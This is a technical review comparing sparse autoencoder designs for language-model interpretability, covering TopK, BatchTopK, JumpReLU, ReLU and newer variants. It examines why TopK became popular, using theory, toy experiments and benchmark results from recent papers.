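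Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* that many SAEs can't fully explain away. In their model, each feature is either on or off, the features are independent, and the input is the sum of the active atoms plus Gaussian noise. If a feature's atom overlaps another without being parallel to it, no choice of weights w, offset b and scalar function f makes f(w·x + b) equal to the probability that the feature is on, given the input x.

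A function of w·x + b can change only along the direction w, whatever the input. But the direction in which the evidence for a feature rises fastest changes with the input, because it depends on which other features are likely to be on. A function of w·x + b therefore can't match that evidence for every input. This limit applies to ReLU, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, and to BatchTopK SAEs once they switch to a fixed threshold.

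It doesn't cover TopK. Whether a latent survives TopK depends on all the other pre-activations, so its value isn't a function of one projection.

### Whether competition helps

TopK's latents compete for k places, and this can give the right answer where no separate test of each latent could. Take the three directions 120 degrees apart from the introduction to superposition, and suppose exactly two features are always active. Here are two inputs:

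| Active features and strengths | Pre-activations | Two largest |
|---|---|---|
| First at 1.0, second at 0.1 | 0.95, −0.40, −0.55 | First and second |
| First at 0.5, third at 0.3 | 0.35, −0.40, 0.05 | First and third |

The second latent has a pre-activation of −0.40 for both inputs, but its feature is active only in the first, so no threshold on that number can classify both correctly. Learning a different projection for the latent wouldn't help, because the inputs without the second feature fill a wedge of the plane, and a function of one projection can only divide the plane along parallel lines. TopK with k = 2 finds the correct pair here and for every other pair of positive strengths.

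The example works only if we know that exactly two features are active and leave out the extra ReLU, which would set the second latent to zero. Even without the ReLU, the second latent's value is wrong, at −0.40 instead of 0.1. But the example proves that competition can do something that a threshold can't.

The competition in TopK still differs from explaining away, in which two features suppress each other only if their atoms overlap. With TopK, a strong latent can displace a weak one even if their atoms are perpendicular and both features are present. In the earlier example, with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), the competition itself caused the error, because TopK selected the false latent in place of a true one.

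Vafaii and colleagues tested explaining away in their own model, BeFOND, which has no encoder. It gives each feature a probability of being active and updates all the probabilities together over several rounds. Removing the interactions between features harmed the learned dictionary more when the true features overlapped more. Restoring only the interactions by which features suppress each other recovered much of the lost quality.

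On Gemma-2-2B, with 524,288 latents, BeFOND scored 0.827 on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without changing others. BatchTopK scored 0.748, and ordinary TopK wasn't among the baselines. BeFOND differs from BatchTopK both in using repeated inference and in how it learns its dictionary. Another iterative model that learns its dictionary more conventionally scored only 0.685, so repeated inference alone doesn't account for BeFOND's result.

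Other iterative methods have also had mixed results. Vafaii and colleagues report that Sun, Wang and Hu improved a BatchTopK SAE's reconstructions by adding solver steps, but that this hardly changed how well its latents predicted labelled concepts.

None of these studies tests whether competition explains why TopK succeeds. Indirect evidence suggests that competition matters little after training, because replacing TopK with a fixed threshold did no harm in Gao and colleagues' work as long as L0 stayed below the training k.

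Competition between latents might still help during training by pushing them to specialise. BatchTopK offers a rough check because it sets one cut-off for a whole batch, usually thousands of inputs, so the latents of a single input barely affect it. This almost removes competition within an input, even in training, yet BatchTopK reconstructed inputs slightly better than TopK in SAEBench at low L0. The result counts against competition as the main cause, but not decisively. BatchTopK also lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, and a gain from this could hide a loss from weaker competition.

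## The view that TopK's assumptions fit the data

BatchTopK reconstructs slightly better than TopK, which suggests that activating the same number of latents on every input isn't ideal. It also suggests another possible reason that some sparsity rules beat others, which is that they make more accurate assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts. TopK may have won for this reason.

TopK assumes that the direction of an input, not its length, determines which latents should fire. Small experiments support this a little. It also assumes that every input has k active features, which is almost certainly false. This error worsens reconstruction surprisingly little, but when k is too low, training pushes the autoencoder toward the wrong features.

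### Which inputs can activate a latent

The proximal derivation treats TopK as a search for the nearest allowed code. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe the other rules in the same way. A projection onto a set S replaces the pre-activations p with the nearest member of S:

$$\Pi_S(p) = \arg\min_{s \in S} \|s - p\|_2^2.$$

For ReLU, S contains every vector without negative entries. For TopK, it contains only those with at most k nonzero entries. JumpReLU needs two pieces:

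$$\text{JumpReLU}(p_i) = \max(p_i - \theta_i,\ 0) + \theta_i\, H(p_i - \theta_i).$$

The first piece is a shifted ReLU. The second contains the step function H, which is equivalent to adding ½ to its argument and projecting the result onto the nearer of 0 and 1.

The projection determines a latent's receptive field, the set of inputs on which it fires. With ReLU, latent $i$ fires when $w_i \cdot x + b_i > 0$, where $w_i$ is its row of encoder weights and $b_i$ is its bias. These inputs form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU's threshold moves the boundary but leaves it flat.

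TopK has a different shape. Suppose a set M of k latents wins on input x, measured from $b_{pre}$. Then $w_m \cdot x \ge w_q \cdot x$ for every latent m in M and every latent q outside it, which makes k(n − k) inequalities. Doubling the length of x leaves them all true, so the inputs on which M wins form a cone with its tip at $b_{pre}$. A latent's receptive field is the union of the cones for all the winning sets that include it. (This holds for TopK without an encoder offset, the version Gao and colleagues used.)

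| Rule | Receptive field of a latent | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Half-space | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | Union of cones | Concepts differ in direction, and all have the same dimension |

Hindupur and colleagues argue that an SAE can give a concept its own latent only if the concept's region in activation space matches a shape that the encoder can produce. They test this on two properties that earlier work reported in language models. The first is that some concepts, such as those that depend on a vector's length as well as its direction, can't be separated from the others by a flat boundary. The second is that concepts differ in dimension, so truth may need a single direction while the circle of weekdays needs a plane.

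### Experiments with clusters

Their test of separability used six clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the centre. The inner clusters are harder to separate because they lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones. For example, one inner cluster is at (1, 0) and the outer clusters are at (1.5, 2.6), (1.5, −2.6) and (−3, 0), so any half-plane that contains the inner cluster also contains at least one outer cluster.

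A latent's F1 score is 1 if it fires on all the points of one cluster and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. A half-plane containing the inner cluster and only one other would score about 0.67, so these latents did worse than a half-plane shape required.

TopK scored somewhat poorly on both kinds of cluster, with no clear gap between them, though it should have done well because every cluster has its own direction. The setup may partly explain this result. The values of k ranged from 4 to 64, but two latents are enough to span a plane, so TopK could reconstruct the data without finding any clusters. Hindupur and colleagues found that it did something like this, using two latents as perpendicular axes for all the data.

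The test with clusters of different dimensions is clearer. It used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. Their total variance was similar, and each cluster's variance was spread evenly over its dimensions. TopK must use the same number of latents on every cluster, and it explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The 6-dimensional cluster needed k = 8, and the 126-dimensional one needed k = 128 or more. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents on the higher-dimensional clusters and explained over 80% of the variance in nearly all of them across the settings tested.

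The pattern also appeared in a two-layer language model trained on sentences from a small artificial grammar. The concepts were parts of speech, whose activations spread over different numbers of dimensions. TopK needed a different k for each part of speech to bring its unexplained variance below 5%. ReLU and JumpReLU had lower F1 scores, which peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech.

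### SpaDE

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE, SpaDE, to handle both properties. Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, which is a point in activation space instead of a direction, and its score is higher the closer the input lies to that point:

$$z = \text{Sparsemax}(-\lambda\, d), \qquad d_i = \|x - w_i\|_2^2.$$

Here λ is a learned scale, not a sparsity penalty. Sparsemax projects the scores onto the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to one. It subtracts the same number from every score and clips at zero, with the number chosen so that the results sum to one. Scores of −0.1, −0.3 and −2 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the last score rises to −0.5, the results are about 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13, and a third latent is active. The latents still compete, as in TopK, but the number of active latents depends on the input.

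Because distance takes length into account, SpaDE can separate an inner cluster from its outer neighbours. It reached an F1 score of 1 on both kinds of cluster and on parts of speech. On activations from DINOv2, a vision model, it had the most selective latents for all ten image classes, with a perfect score on a few, including French horns and gas pumps.

These results are good evidence that an SAE's design affects which concepts it finds, but weaker evidence about SAEs on large language models. The dictionaries had only 128 to 512 latents, and the experiments treated concepts as mutually exclusive, so each input belonged to one cluster, part of speech or class. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't claim that SpaDE is the best design in general.

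The limit matters because SAEs are meant for activations that combine many features. If the feature directions are perpendicular, feature i is active exactly when $v_i \cdot x > 0$. This region is a half-space, which is the shape ReLU produces. TopK doesn't produce a half-space, because whether latent i fires also depends on the strength of unrelated features. So the cones may suit data in which each input has one concept, but they aren't obviously right for sums of features.

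The cones also seem unlikely to explain TopK's success, because switching to a threshold after training replaces them with half-spaces and does little visible harm.

### Sparsity rules as beliefs about codes

A Bayesian reading makes the assumptions easier to compare. Suppose nature first draws a sparse code z, then builds the activation from it and adds Gaussian noise with variance s² in each dimension. Let the probability of a code fall with a penalty R, in proportion to $e^{-\beta R(z)}$. This is the prior, the belief about codes before seeing the input. The most probable code for an input x then minimises

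$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\|x - b_{pre} - W_{dec}\,z\|_2^2 + \beta R(z).$$

Multiplying by 2s² gives the sparse coding problem with λ = 2s²β. A penalty therefore corresponds to a belief about which codes are common, and the penalty should be larger when the data is noisier.

The L1 penalty corresponds to an exponential distribution for each latent value, independent of the others. This is an odd belief for sparse data. An exponential distribution gives no probability to a value of exactly zero, although the most probable code under it often contains zeros. TopK corresponds to a belief that all codes with at most k active latents are equally plausible and all others impossible. (Strictly, the values need some upper limit for this to be a probability distribution.)

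*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* criticises the ordinary SAE objective for treating the features of one input as independent. TopK hardly improves on this. If every set of 32 latents out of 32,768 is equally likely, a latent's chance of being active is 32/32,768. Knowing that one other latent is active lowers this by about 3%, to 31/32,767. Under this assumption, an active latent for French text would make a latent for Paris slightly less likely to be active.

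The two beliefs differ much more about the number of active features. If each feature is present independently and the average input has 32, the standard deviation is about 5.7, and about 45% of inputs have more than 32 active features, which TopK with k = 32 doesn't allow.

*Priors in Time* (2025) derives the difference between TopK and BatchTopK using Lagrange multipliers, which act like a penalty on each active latent. TopK sets a separate penalty for every input, while BatchTopK sets one for the whole batch. In the earlier example with two inputs, if the atoms are perpendicular, a latent is worth keeping when its squared pre-activation exceeds the penalty.

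| Input | Largest pre-activations | Prices that keep exactly two latents |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0, 2.5, 0.9 | 0.81 to 6.25 |
| Second | 4.0, 3.5, 2.8 | 7.84 to 12.25 |

No single penalty per active latent keeps two latents on each input. A penalty of 7 keeps one latent on the first input and three on the second, as BatchTopK did. TopK in effect applies a higher penalty to the second input, so it drops a latent with a value of 2.8 there while keeping one with a value of 2.5 on the first. It is hard to see why a model's activations would justify this.

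Almost any penalty can be written as a prior, so writing TopK's rule as one doesn't show that the prior is true. But it makes clear that the prior is wrong if the number of active features varies, which raises the question of how much this error matters.

### What a fixed number costs

Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed Gemma-2-2B activations better than TopK at every k they tried. It also reconstructed them better than JumpReLU, but k = 16 was the only setting where it did less damage to the language model's predictions.

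Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, give exact figures for GPT-2 small, with 12,288 latents. These are the normalised squared errors at layer 8:

| k | TopK | BatchTopK | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0824 | 0.0807 | 2.0% |
| 64 | 0.0653 | 0.0636 | 2.5% |
| 128 | 0.0498 | 0.0480 | 3.6% |
| 256 | 0.0322 | 0.0301 | 6.5% |

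At layer 6, the reduction grew from 3% at k = 32 to 10% at k = 256. So letting the number of active latents vary helps, but not by much in the range of k most researchers use. Based on interpolation between the first two rows, BatchTopK's gain at k = 32 is about what TopK would gain from two more active latents.

BatchTopK's gain over TopK may understate how much TopK loses by using a fixed number of latents, because BatchTopK isn't an ideal way to vary that number. It gives more latents to inputs with large pre-activations, which aren't necessarily the inputs with the most features. Even so, the small gain helps explain how TopK could do so well even though its assumption of a fixed number looks very wrong.

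A trained TopK SAE is also tied to its k. When Gao and colleagues switched to a threshold, it worked less well above the training k, plausibly because the extra latents had never been trained to be active alongside the first k. So someone who later finds that k was too small can't simply raise it, and may need to retrain the SAE.

Lee and colleagues tried to remove k altogether. Their rule, top-AFA, uses the fact that for unit-length atoms $w_i$ and an exact code,

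$$\|x\|_2^2 = \|z\|_2^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} z_i z_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

If the atoms are nearly perpendicular, the last sum may be small, and the code should be about as long as the input. Top-AFA therefore ranks the latents and keeps however many bring the code's length closest to the input's. An extra term in the loss, $(\|z\|_2 - \|x\|_2)^2$, also penalizes the difference between the two lengths.

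Deriving the number of latents from the input is attractive, but the theorem behind the idea is too weak to justify it for a dictionary this large. The theorem bounds the gap between the two squared lengths by $\mu(n-1)\|z\|_2^2$, where μ is the mutual coherence. For 12,288 atoms in 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.035, so the allowed gap is at least 429 times the squared length of the code. Counting only 32 active latents would reduce the multiplier to about 1.08, which would still allow their contributions to cancel completely.

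The results don't settle the choice of k either. On layer 6, top-AFA's best error was 0.000164, slightly lower than that of any TopK run, but it used about 2,037 latents on average. BatchTopK reached 0.000165 with 1,024. Both used more latents than the activation's 768 dimensions, so neither code is sparse in a useful sense. When Lee and colleagues reduced the weight on the length term to 1/128, top-AFA used about 315 latents and its error rose to 0.132, five times that of TopK with 256. The weight therefore controlled sparsity in place of k, and it also needed tuning.

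Other researchers have made k trainable by smoothing the ranking so that gradients can adjust the number of latents for each input. This directly addresses the assumption that every input uses the same number of latents, without tying that number to the input's length.

### Why a low k rewards mixed features

A wrong k can look harmless when judged by reconstruction error, because the dictionary adapts to that k. *Sparse but Wrong*, by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, shows that when k is too low, this adaptation damages the features.

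Suppose an SAE has two latents and k = 1, and the data contains two perpendicular features, $v_1$ and $v_2$, each with strength 1 when active. The first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. With the true dictionary, the SAE can reconstruct only one of the two features when both are present, which gives an error of 1 on those inputs and 0.4 on average. If the first atom tilts towards the second feature, pointing along $0.6\,v_1 + 0.4\,v_2$, the average error falls to about 0.15. The SAE now makes a small error when the first feature is alone, but its error when both are present is much smaller than before.

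A better solution than tilting is to set one atom to $v_1$ and point the other halfway between the two features, which makes the error zero. The example is slightly unfair, since the second feature never occurs alone and one could reasonably treat the pair as a feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a more general result that doesn't depend on this.

Consider any number of perpendicular features and a TopK SAE with one latent for each. The encoder is the transpose of the decoder, and there are no offsets. Start from the true dictionary and tilt atom i slightly towards feature j, keeping its length at one:

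$$w_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{v_i + \varepsilon\, v_j}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}}.$$

For a small enough tilt, TopK almost always selects the same latents as before, provided that exact ties have probability zero. The error changes only in the plane of $v_i$ and $v_j$, where the features have strengths $a_i$ and $a_j$. When latent i is on, there are three cases:

| Case | Error in the plane | Slope at ε = 0 |
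|---|---|---|
| Feature j is active, but latent j misses the top k | $(a_j - \varepsilon a_i)^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ | $-2a_i a_j$ |
| Feature j is active, and latent j is selected | $\varepsilon^2(a_i^2 + a_j^2)/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ | 0 |
| Feature j is absent | $\varepsilon^2 a_i^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ | 0 |

If latent i is off, the tilt changes nothing. The slope of the average error is therefore

$$-2\,P(\text{latent } j \text{ is left out})\ \mathbb{E}[a_i a_j \mid \text{latent } j \text{ is left out}],$$

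where "left out" means the first row of the table. This is negative whenever that case can occur at all.

The tilt lowers the average error because the error it removes grows with ε, while the error it adds grows only with ε². For example, let $a_i = 2$, $a_j = 1$ and ε = 0.01. When TopK leaves out latent j, the tilt reduces the error by about 0.04. When both latents fire, it adds about 0.0005. The tilt therefore lowers the average error even if the second case is almost 80 times as common as the first. Gradient descent starting at the true dictionary would move away from the true features.

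The condition is easy to meet. If any inputs have more than k active features, TopK must leave out some active feature while selecting another, so the true dictionary isn't a local minimum. Setting k to the average number of active features doesn't prevent this. If features are independent and an average of 32 are active, the proof would apply at k = 32 because about 45% of inputs have more than that. To avoid the problem, k would have to be at least the largest number of features active on any input. TopK would then have places left over on inputs with fewer active features, which would do no harm if the atoms were perpendicular, since absent features would have pre-activations of zero, but if the atoms overlapped, interference would cause absent features to be selected.

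### Toy models with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect mainly with BatchTopK, which can have a fractional average L0. In their smallest model, five perpendicular features were each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then initialized another SAE with the true dictionary but set its L0 to 1.8. Its latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the feature they were correlated with.

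The component was negative when the correlation was −0.4, and there was no mixing when there was no correlation. The theorem doesn't account for this, because strengths are positive and the slope always favours a positive tilt. The difference probably comes from the offsets, which the theorem leaves out. An offset can supply the average contribution of a missing feature, so an atom gains only by representing how the feature differs from its average. The experiments therefore support the general idea better than they support the exact proof.

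A larger model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was also 11, it again learned the true features. When its L0 was 5, every latent was mixed, and the SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same L0. When its L0 was 18, some latents were bad, but many others were correct.

When L0 is too low, wrong features reconstruct the input better than the true ones. When it is too high, the true dictionary reconstructs the input perfectly, but other dictionaries may too, and the loss does not favor the true one.

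In the toy experiments, lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training also produced the correct features, while raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong. Makhzani and Frey had started with a large k and lowered it to keep units from dying. These results suggest that their schedule might also help the autoencoder learn the correct features, as long as k doesn't end too low.

JumpReLU showed the same general pattern in the 50-feature model, but its L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths. A researcher using TopK has to supply L0, and the right value can depend on the size of the dictionary. When the SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 features, the latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features.

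### The right k for a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms. If many atoms contain part of the same feature, they point in more similar directions and the average rises. In the 50-feature model, the average was lowest at the true L0.

They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Scores on more than 100 sparse probing tasks peaked at about the same L0. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100, and many of the TopK settings discussed so far are lower still.

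Two different measures agree, which makes it plausible that common settings are too low. But 200 isn't a precise estimate. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the cosine curve was nearly flat over a wide range above that value, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure more for ruling out bad settings than for finding the best one. They also didn't train ordinary TopK SAEs on language models. They expect their results to apply to TopK because BatchTopK is so similar, and the theorem gives some reason to think TopK would do worse, since it can't give extra latents to inputs that need them.

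There may be no single right L0. At an L0 of 750, some Gemma latents seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK on sparse probing at high L0, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold. It gains this advantage by relaxing competition between latents even further than BatchTopK does.

Raising k brings back the problem of interference. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions. If 200 of 32,768 features were active at equal strength, TopK with the true dictionary would find only about 140 of them, by the same rough arithmetic as in the earlier random-atom example. A trained encoder or a better arrangement of features might do better. But with a k of 32, TopK would leave out at least 168 active features on every input, which would create the incentive to mix features that the theorem describes.

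Fit to the data is therefore a poor explanation for TopK's success. TopK's distinctive assumption is that every input activates the same number of features, and both BatchTopK and JumpReLU do better in some respects by dropping it. TopK seems to have succeeded despite this assumption, because the assumption raised reconstruction error by only a few percent at the usual settings and the damage to the features didn't show up in the measure researchers used to choose between methods.

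## The view that TopK won on convenience

If researchers compared designs using a measure that hid damage to the features, TopK may have succeeded for reasons other than better features. It is easy to tune, and it was introduced with a well-engineered training recipe. The usual benchmark also happens to measure the quantity that TopK training minimises.

Convenience explains quite well why researchers preferred TopK to Gated SAEs, which reconstructed activations about as accurately. It explains TopK's lead over ReLU less convincingly, because Anthropic's team found the same lead without the auxiliary loss and after tuning TopK less than it had tuned its own ReLU SAE.

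### Setting L0 directly

A researcher who wants 32 active latents per input sets k to 32 and trains one TopK SAE. With an L1 penalty, the researcher has to guess a value of λ, train an SAE, measure its L0, and try another value if the L0 isn't close to 32.

The toy experiments by Bal show how indirect this is. Penalty strengths of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 gave average L0 values of 14.7, 10.7, 7.9 and 4.4, so raising λ by a factor of 33 reduced L0 by a factor of only 3.3. Getting an L0 of 6 would require interpolating to a λ of about 0.06 and training another SAE to check, whereas setting k = 6 gave an L0 of 6.00.

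A good value of λ also doesn't transfer easily. If all the activations double, the squared error quadruples while the L1 norm only doubles, so λ has to double to keep the same balance. Rescaling the inputs to a standard length avoids this problem, but λ may still need adjusting for a new layer or dictionary size, whereas k means the same thing in every case.

Suppose a study needs six exact L0 values at each of three dictionary sizes. TopK needs 18 runs, while L1 needs 54 if each target takes three attempts. These runs can take a lot of compute. If Gao and colleagues ran all 20 combinations of settings in the sweep for their ReLU baseline on GPT-2 small, at about 51 billion tokens each, the total would be roughly a trillion tokens.

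The saving is smaller if the researcher only wants a curve of error against L0. They can trace the curve with a range of λ values and interpolate between the points. Gao and colleagues did this when they compared methods at an L0 of 128. But TopK made it much easier to fit their scaling law in n and k, because every run had exactly the n and k they chose. They contrast this with earlier scaling work at Anthropic, which fixed the weighting of reconstruction and sparsity rather than sparsity itself.

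Convenience probably mattered most in the choice between TopK and Gated SAEs, because a Gated SAE still needs a search over λ and extra compute at each training step. Later users mention ease of use. For example, *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), which uses SAEs to follow a model's representations of two languages, describes TopK as "easier to train" than ReLU and better at reconstruction, citing Gao and colleagues for both.

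The advantage isn't permanent, because software can find the penalty that gives a chosen L0. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use a controller that adjusts the penalty during training, so L1 and JumpReLU SAEs reach each target in one run, as TopK does. Setting L0 exactly is also only useful if one knows what value to choose. *Sparse but Wrong* criticises the usual comparison plots for treating L0 as a free parameter with no correct value, a habit that is easy to fall into when L0 is easy to change.

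### The rest of the recipe

The OpenAI paper by Gao and colleagues introduced the TopK activation rule along with methods for preventing dead latents, choosing learning rates for large dictionaries and training across many processors. They also released their code, a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small and a tool for viewing latents. Anyone who adopted TopK from this work also got the other methods and releases, so some of the credit given to TopK may belong to them.

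They tested several parts of the recipe separately, all at k = 32. The test of dead latents used an SAE with 2 million latents, while the tests of starting weights, the encoder offset and atom length used about 131,000.

| Part of the recipe | Effect in their tests | ReLU baseline on GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder starts parallel to the decoder | Substantially lower error, fewer dead latents | Apparently the same |
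| Auxiliary loss (AuxK) | Fewer dead latents | Periodic resets instead |
| Encoder's starting scale matched to the inputs | None with a parallel start, slightly harmful without it | Default scale |
| No encoder offset | Same final error, slightly slower convergence | Offset kept |
| Atoms kept at unit length | Slightly lower error | Same |
| Running average of the weights | Slightly less sensitivity to the learning rate | Same |

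Only the parallel start made a large difference to reconstruction error in these tests, and the ReLU baseline seems to have used it too. Gao and colleagues describe it as the starting point for their autoencoders in general, and the only difference in initialization they mention for the baselines is the scale.

The auxiliary loss is a clearer difference in treatment, but it probably doesn't explain TopK's lead over ReLU, because resets kept dead latents about as rare in the ReLU baselines. (For GPT-4, the baselines used a penalty that increased gradually over the first 5% of training instead of resets.) Gao and colleagues don't report a direct swap, with the auxiliary loss added to ReLU and the resets to TopK, which would have settled the matter.

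They also used the same batch size for both, 131,072 tokens, where earlier work typically used 2,048 or 4,096. The larger batch could have hurt a baseline developed with small ones, but in their own tests batch size made little difference to the final error when the other settings were right. The ReLU SAEs also still got about 390,000 updates from 51 billion tokens. There is no obvious sign that the test was unfair, at least on GPT-2 small.

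The engineering probably mattered more for how large an SAE they could train. The highest learning rate that still converged fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of latents, so going from 32,768 latents to 16 million means lowering it by a factor of about 22. This let them tune the learning rate on small SAEs and extrapolate to larger ones. They also wrote sparse kernels that skip multiplications by zero in the decoder and in most of the gradient calculations, which in theory makes training up to six times more efficient. The encoder still has to compute every pre-activation, because TopK selects the largest ones by comparing them all.

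Sparse kernels suit TopK particularly well because the number of active latents is fixed from the first training step. A ReLU SAE becomes sparse only as the penalty takes effect, and the number of active latents varies between inputs, which makes memory use harder to plan. This practical advantage comes from the TopK rule itself, but it has no bearing on whether the latents match real features.

### A benchmark that matches the training loss

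The reconstruction-sparsity frontier scores a TopK SAE on its own training objective, squared error at a fixed L0. An L1 SAE minimises something else.

With λ = 1 in the earlier example of a single feature with strength 3, a latent value of 3 gives no reconstruction error but a penalty of 3. A value of 2.5 gives an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 2.5, for a lower total of 2.75. L1 training therefore leads to 2.5, which scores worse on the frontier because of its reconstruction error. If the benchmark were squared error plus the L1 norm, the TopK value of 3 would score worse.

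There is also a simple reason to expect TopK to outperform ReLU on the frontier. If a ReLU SAE never has more than k active latents on an input, replacing its ReLU with TopK does not change the codes or the error, as long as the encoder offset is kept and any negative values are clipped. This is because every positive pre-activation is already among the k largest. The best TopK SAE of this kind is therefore at least as accurate as the best such ReLU SAE on any data.

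This doesn't quite settle the comparisons researchers make, because they match the average L0, which lets a ReLU SAE use more than k latents on some inputs. Gradient descent also may not find the best TopK SAE. But if training works, lower squared error from TopK is roughly what one should expect, even when neither method finds the true features.

Re-optimising the latent values of both SAEs after training, as in the test of shrinkage, makes the comparison fairer. Bal did this for a TopK SAE with k = 4 and an L1 SAE with an average L0 of 4.2, on toy activations that packed 22 well-represented features into eight dimensions. Re-optimising cut the L1 error by 91% and the TopK error by 65%. Applying these percentages to the original average errors, 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK, gives about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK.

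In this toy model, the adjustment seems to reverse the ranking, and the small difference in L0 is unlikely to explain the reversal. The same kind of adjustment closed only part of the gap on GPT-2 small, a result that is more relevant to real use. Bal also found TopK errors around a tenth as large as L1 errors when L0 was between 9 and 13, but those codes had more active latents than the activations had dimensions, so they weren't sparse in any useful sense.

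Measures outside the training loss are a better test of the convenience account. On one such measure in Bal's runs, TopK with k = 4 had an atom with a cosine of at least 0.90 for all 22 features, compared with 77% of them for L1. But the L1 runs averaged an L0 of 4.4, and the match got worse for both methods as L0 rose. Interpolating between the TopK runs gives about 90% at an L0 of 4.4, so the fair gap is closer to 13 percentage points, with only three seeds per setting. On GPT-2 small, TopK's advantage was larger for the language model's predictions, which neither method trained on, than for squared error. The choice of benchmark alone does not easily explain this.

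### Stronger baselines

If TopK's advantage came mainly from easier tuning, it should shrink when the other designs are tuned equally well. Its advantage over JumpReLU does roughly that. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. They used a controller to match L0 across designs, at values from 15 to 45, and ran five seeds at each setting.

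BatchTopK and JumpReLU detected features almost equally well when L0 was 20 or 25, and were very close on reconstruction and on the match between atoms and true features. When each feature's strength varied more from input to input, the plain L1 SAEs had the best-matching atoms of all the designs. Every design got worse at detecting features in that setting, because weak activations are hard to tell apart from interference. The comparison didn't include ordinary TopK, but it suggests that L1's poor reputation depends partly on the data and the measure used.

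Another way to help the baseline is to make the data easier to learn from. Activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, and the squared error mostly reflects the directions with the most variance. Whitening removes this imbalance. It rotates the activations to their principal directions and rescales each direction to have a variance of one. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations, with eigenvectors in the columns of E and eigenvalues on the diagonal of D, then

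$$C = E D E^{\top}, \qquad x_{white} = D^{-1/2} E^{\top}(x - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained ReLU and TopK SAEs with and without whitening on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs worked on whitened activations, but the training loss compared reconstructions with the originals after undoing the transformation. These are averages over all their settings:

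| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened | TopK's lead before | TopK's lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 | −0.003 | −0.003 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 | 0.135 | 0.033 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 | 0.120 | 0.054 |

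Whitening hardly changed TopK's lead over ReLU in reconstruction, but it cut that lead by about three-quarters on spurious correlations and by just over half on probe perturbation. The lead shrank almost entirely because ReLU improved, since TopK's changes on those two measures weren't statistically significant. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that some designs may already get part of the benefit of whitening, or of easier optimisation, from their architecture.

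That would fit the convenience account well, but the TopK and ReLU SAEs weren't matched on L0. The TopK SAEs had k = 80 or 160, while the ReLU SAEs had three fixed penalty strengths. Because the penalty applies to latents computed from whitened activations, the same λ may produce a different L0 with whitening than without it, and some of ReLU's improvement could come from that change in sparsity. Repeating the experiment with a controller that holds L0 fixed would show how much.

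### Putting a penalty back

The simplest argument for TopK was that it removed the sparsity penalty. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, found that adding a penalty back can make latents more consistent without worsening reconstruction. They worked only with vision models, training SAEs with 8,192 latents and k = 32, 64 or 128 on image embeddings from three models and two datasets.

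They tried two penalties, both applied to the activations before TopK selects among them. The first is an L1 penalty on latents outside the top k, so it doesn't directly shrink the selected values. The second is the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm (the vector's length). Four equal values have a ratio of 2, while a single nonzero value has a ratio of 1, so the penalty favours concentrating activity in fewer latents. Halving every value leaves the ratio unchanged, so the penalty gives no general incentive to shrink activations.

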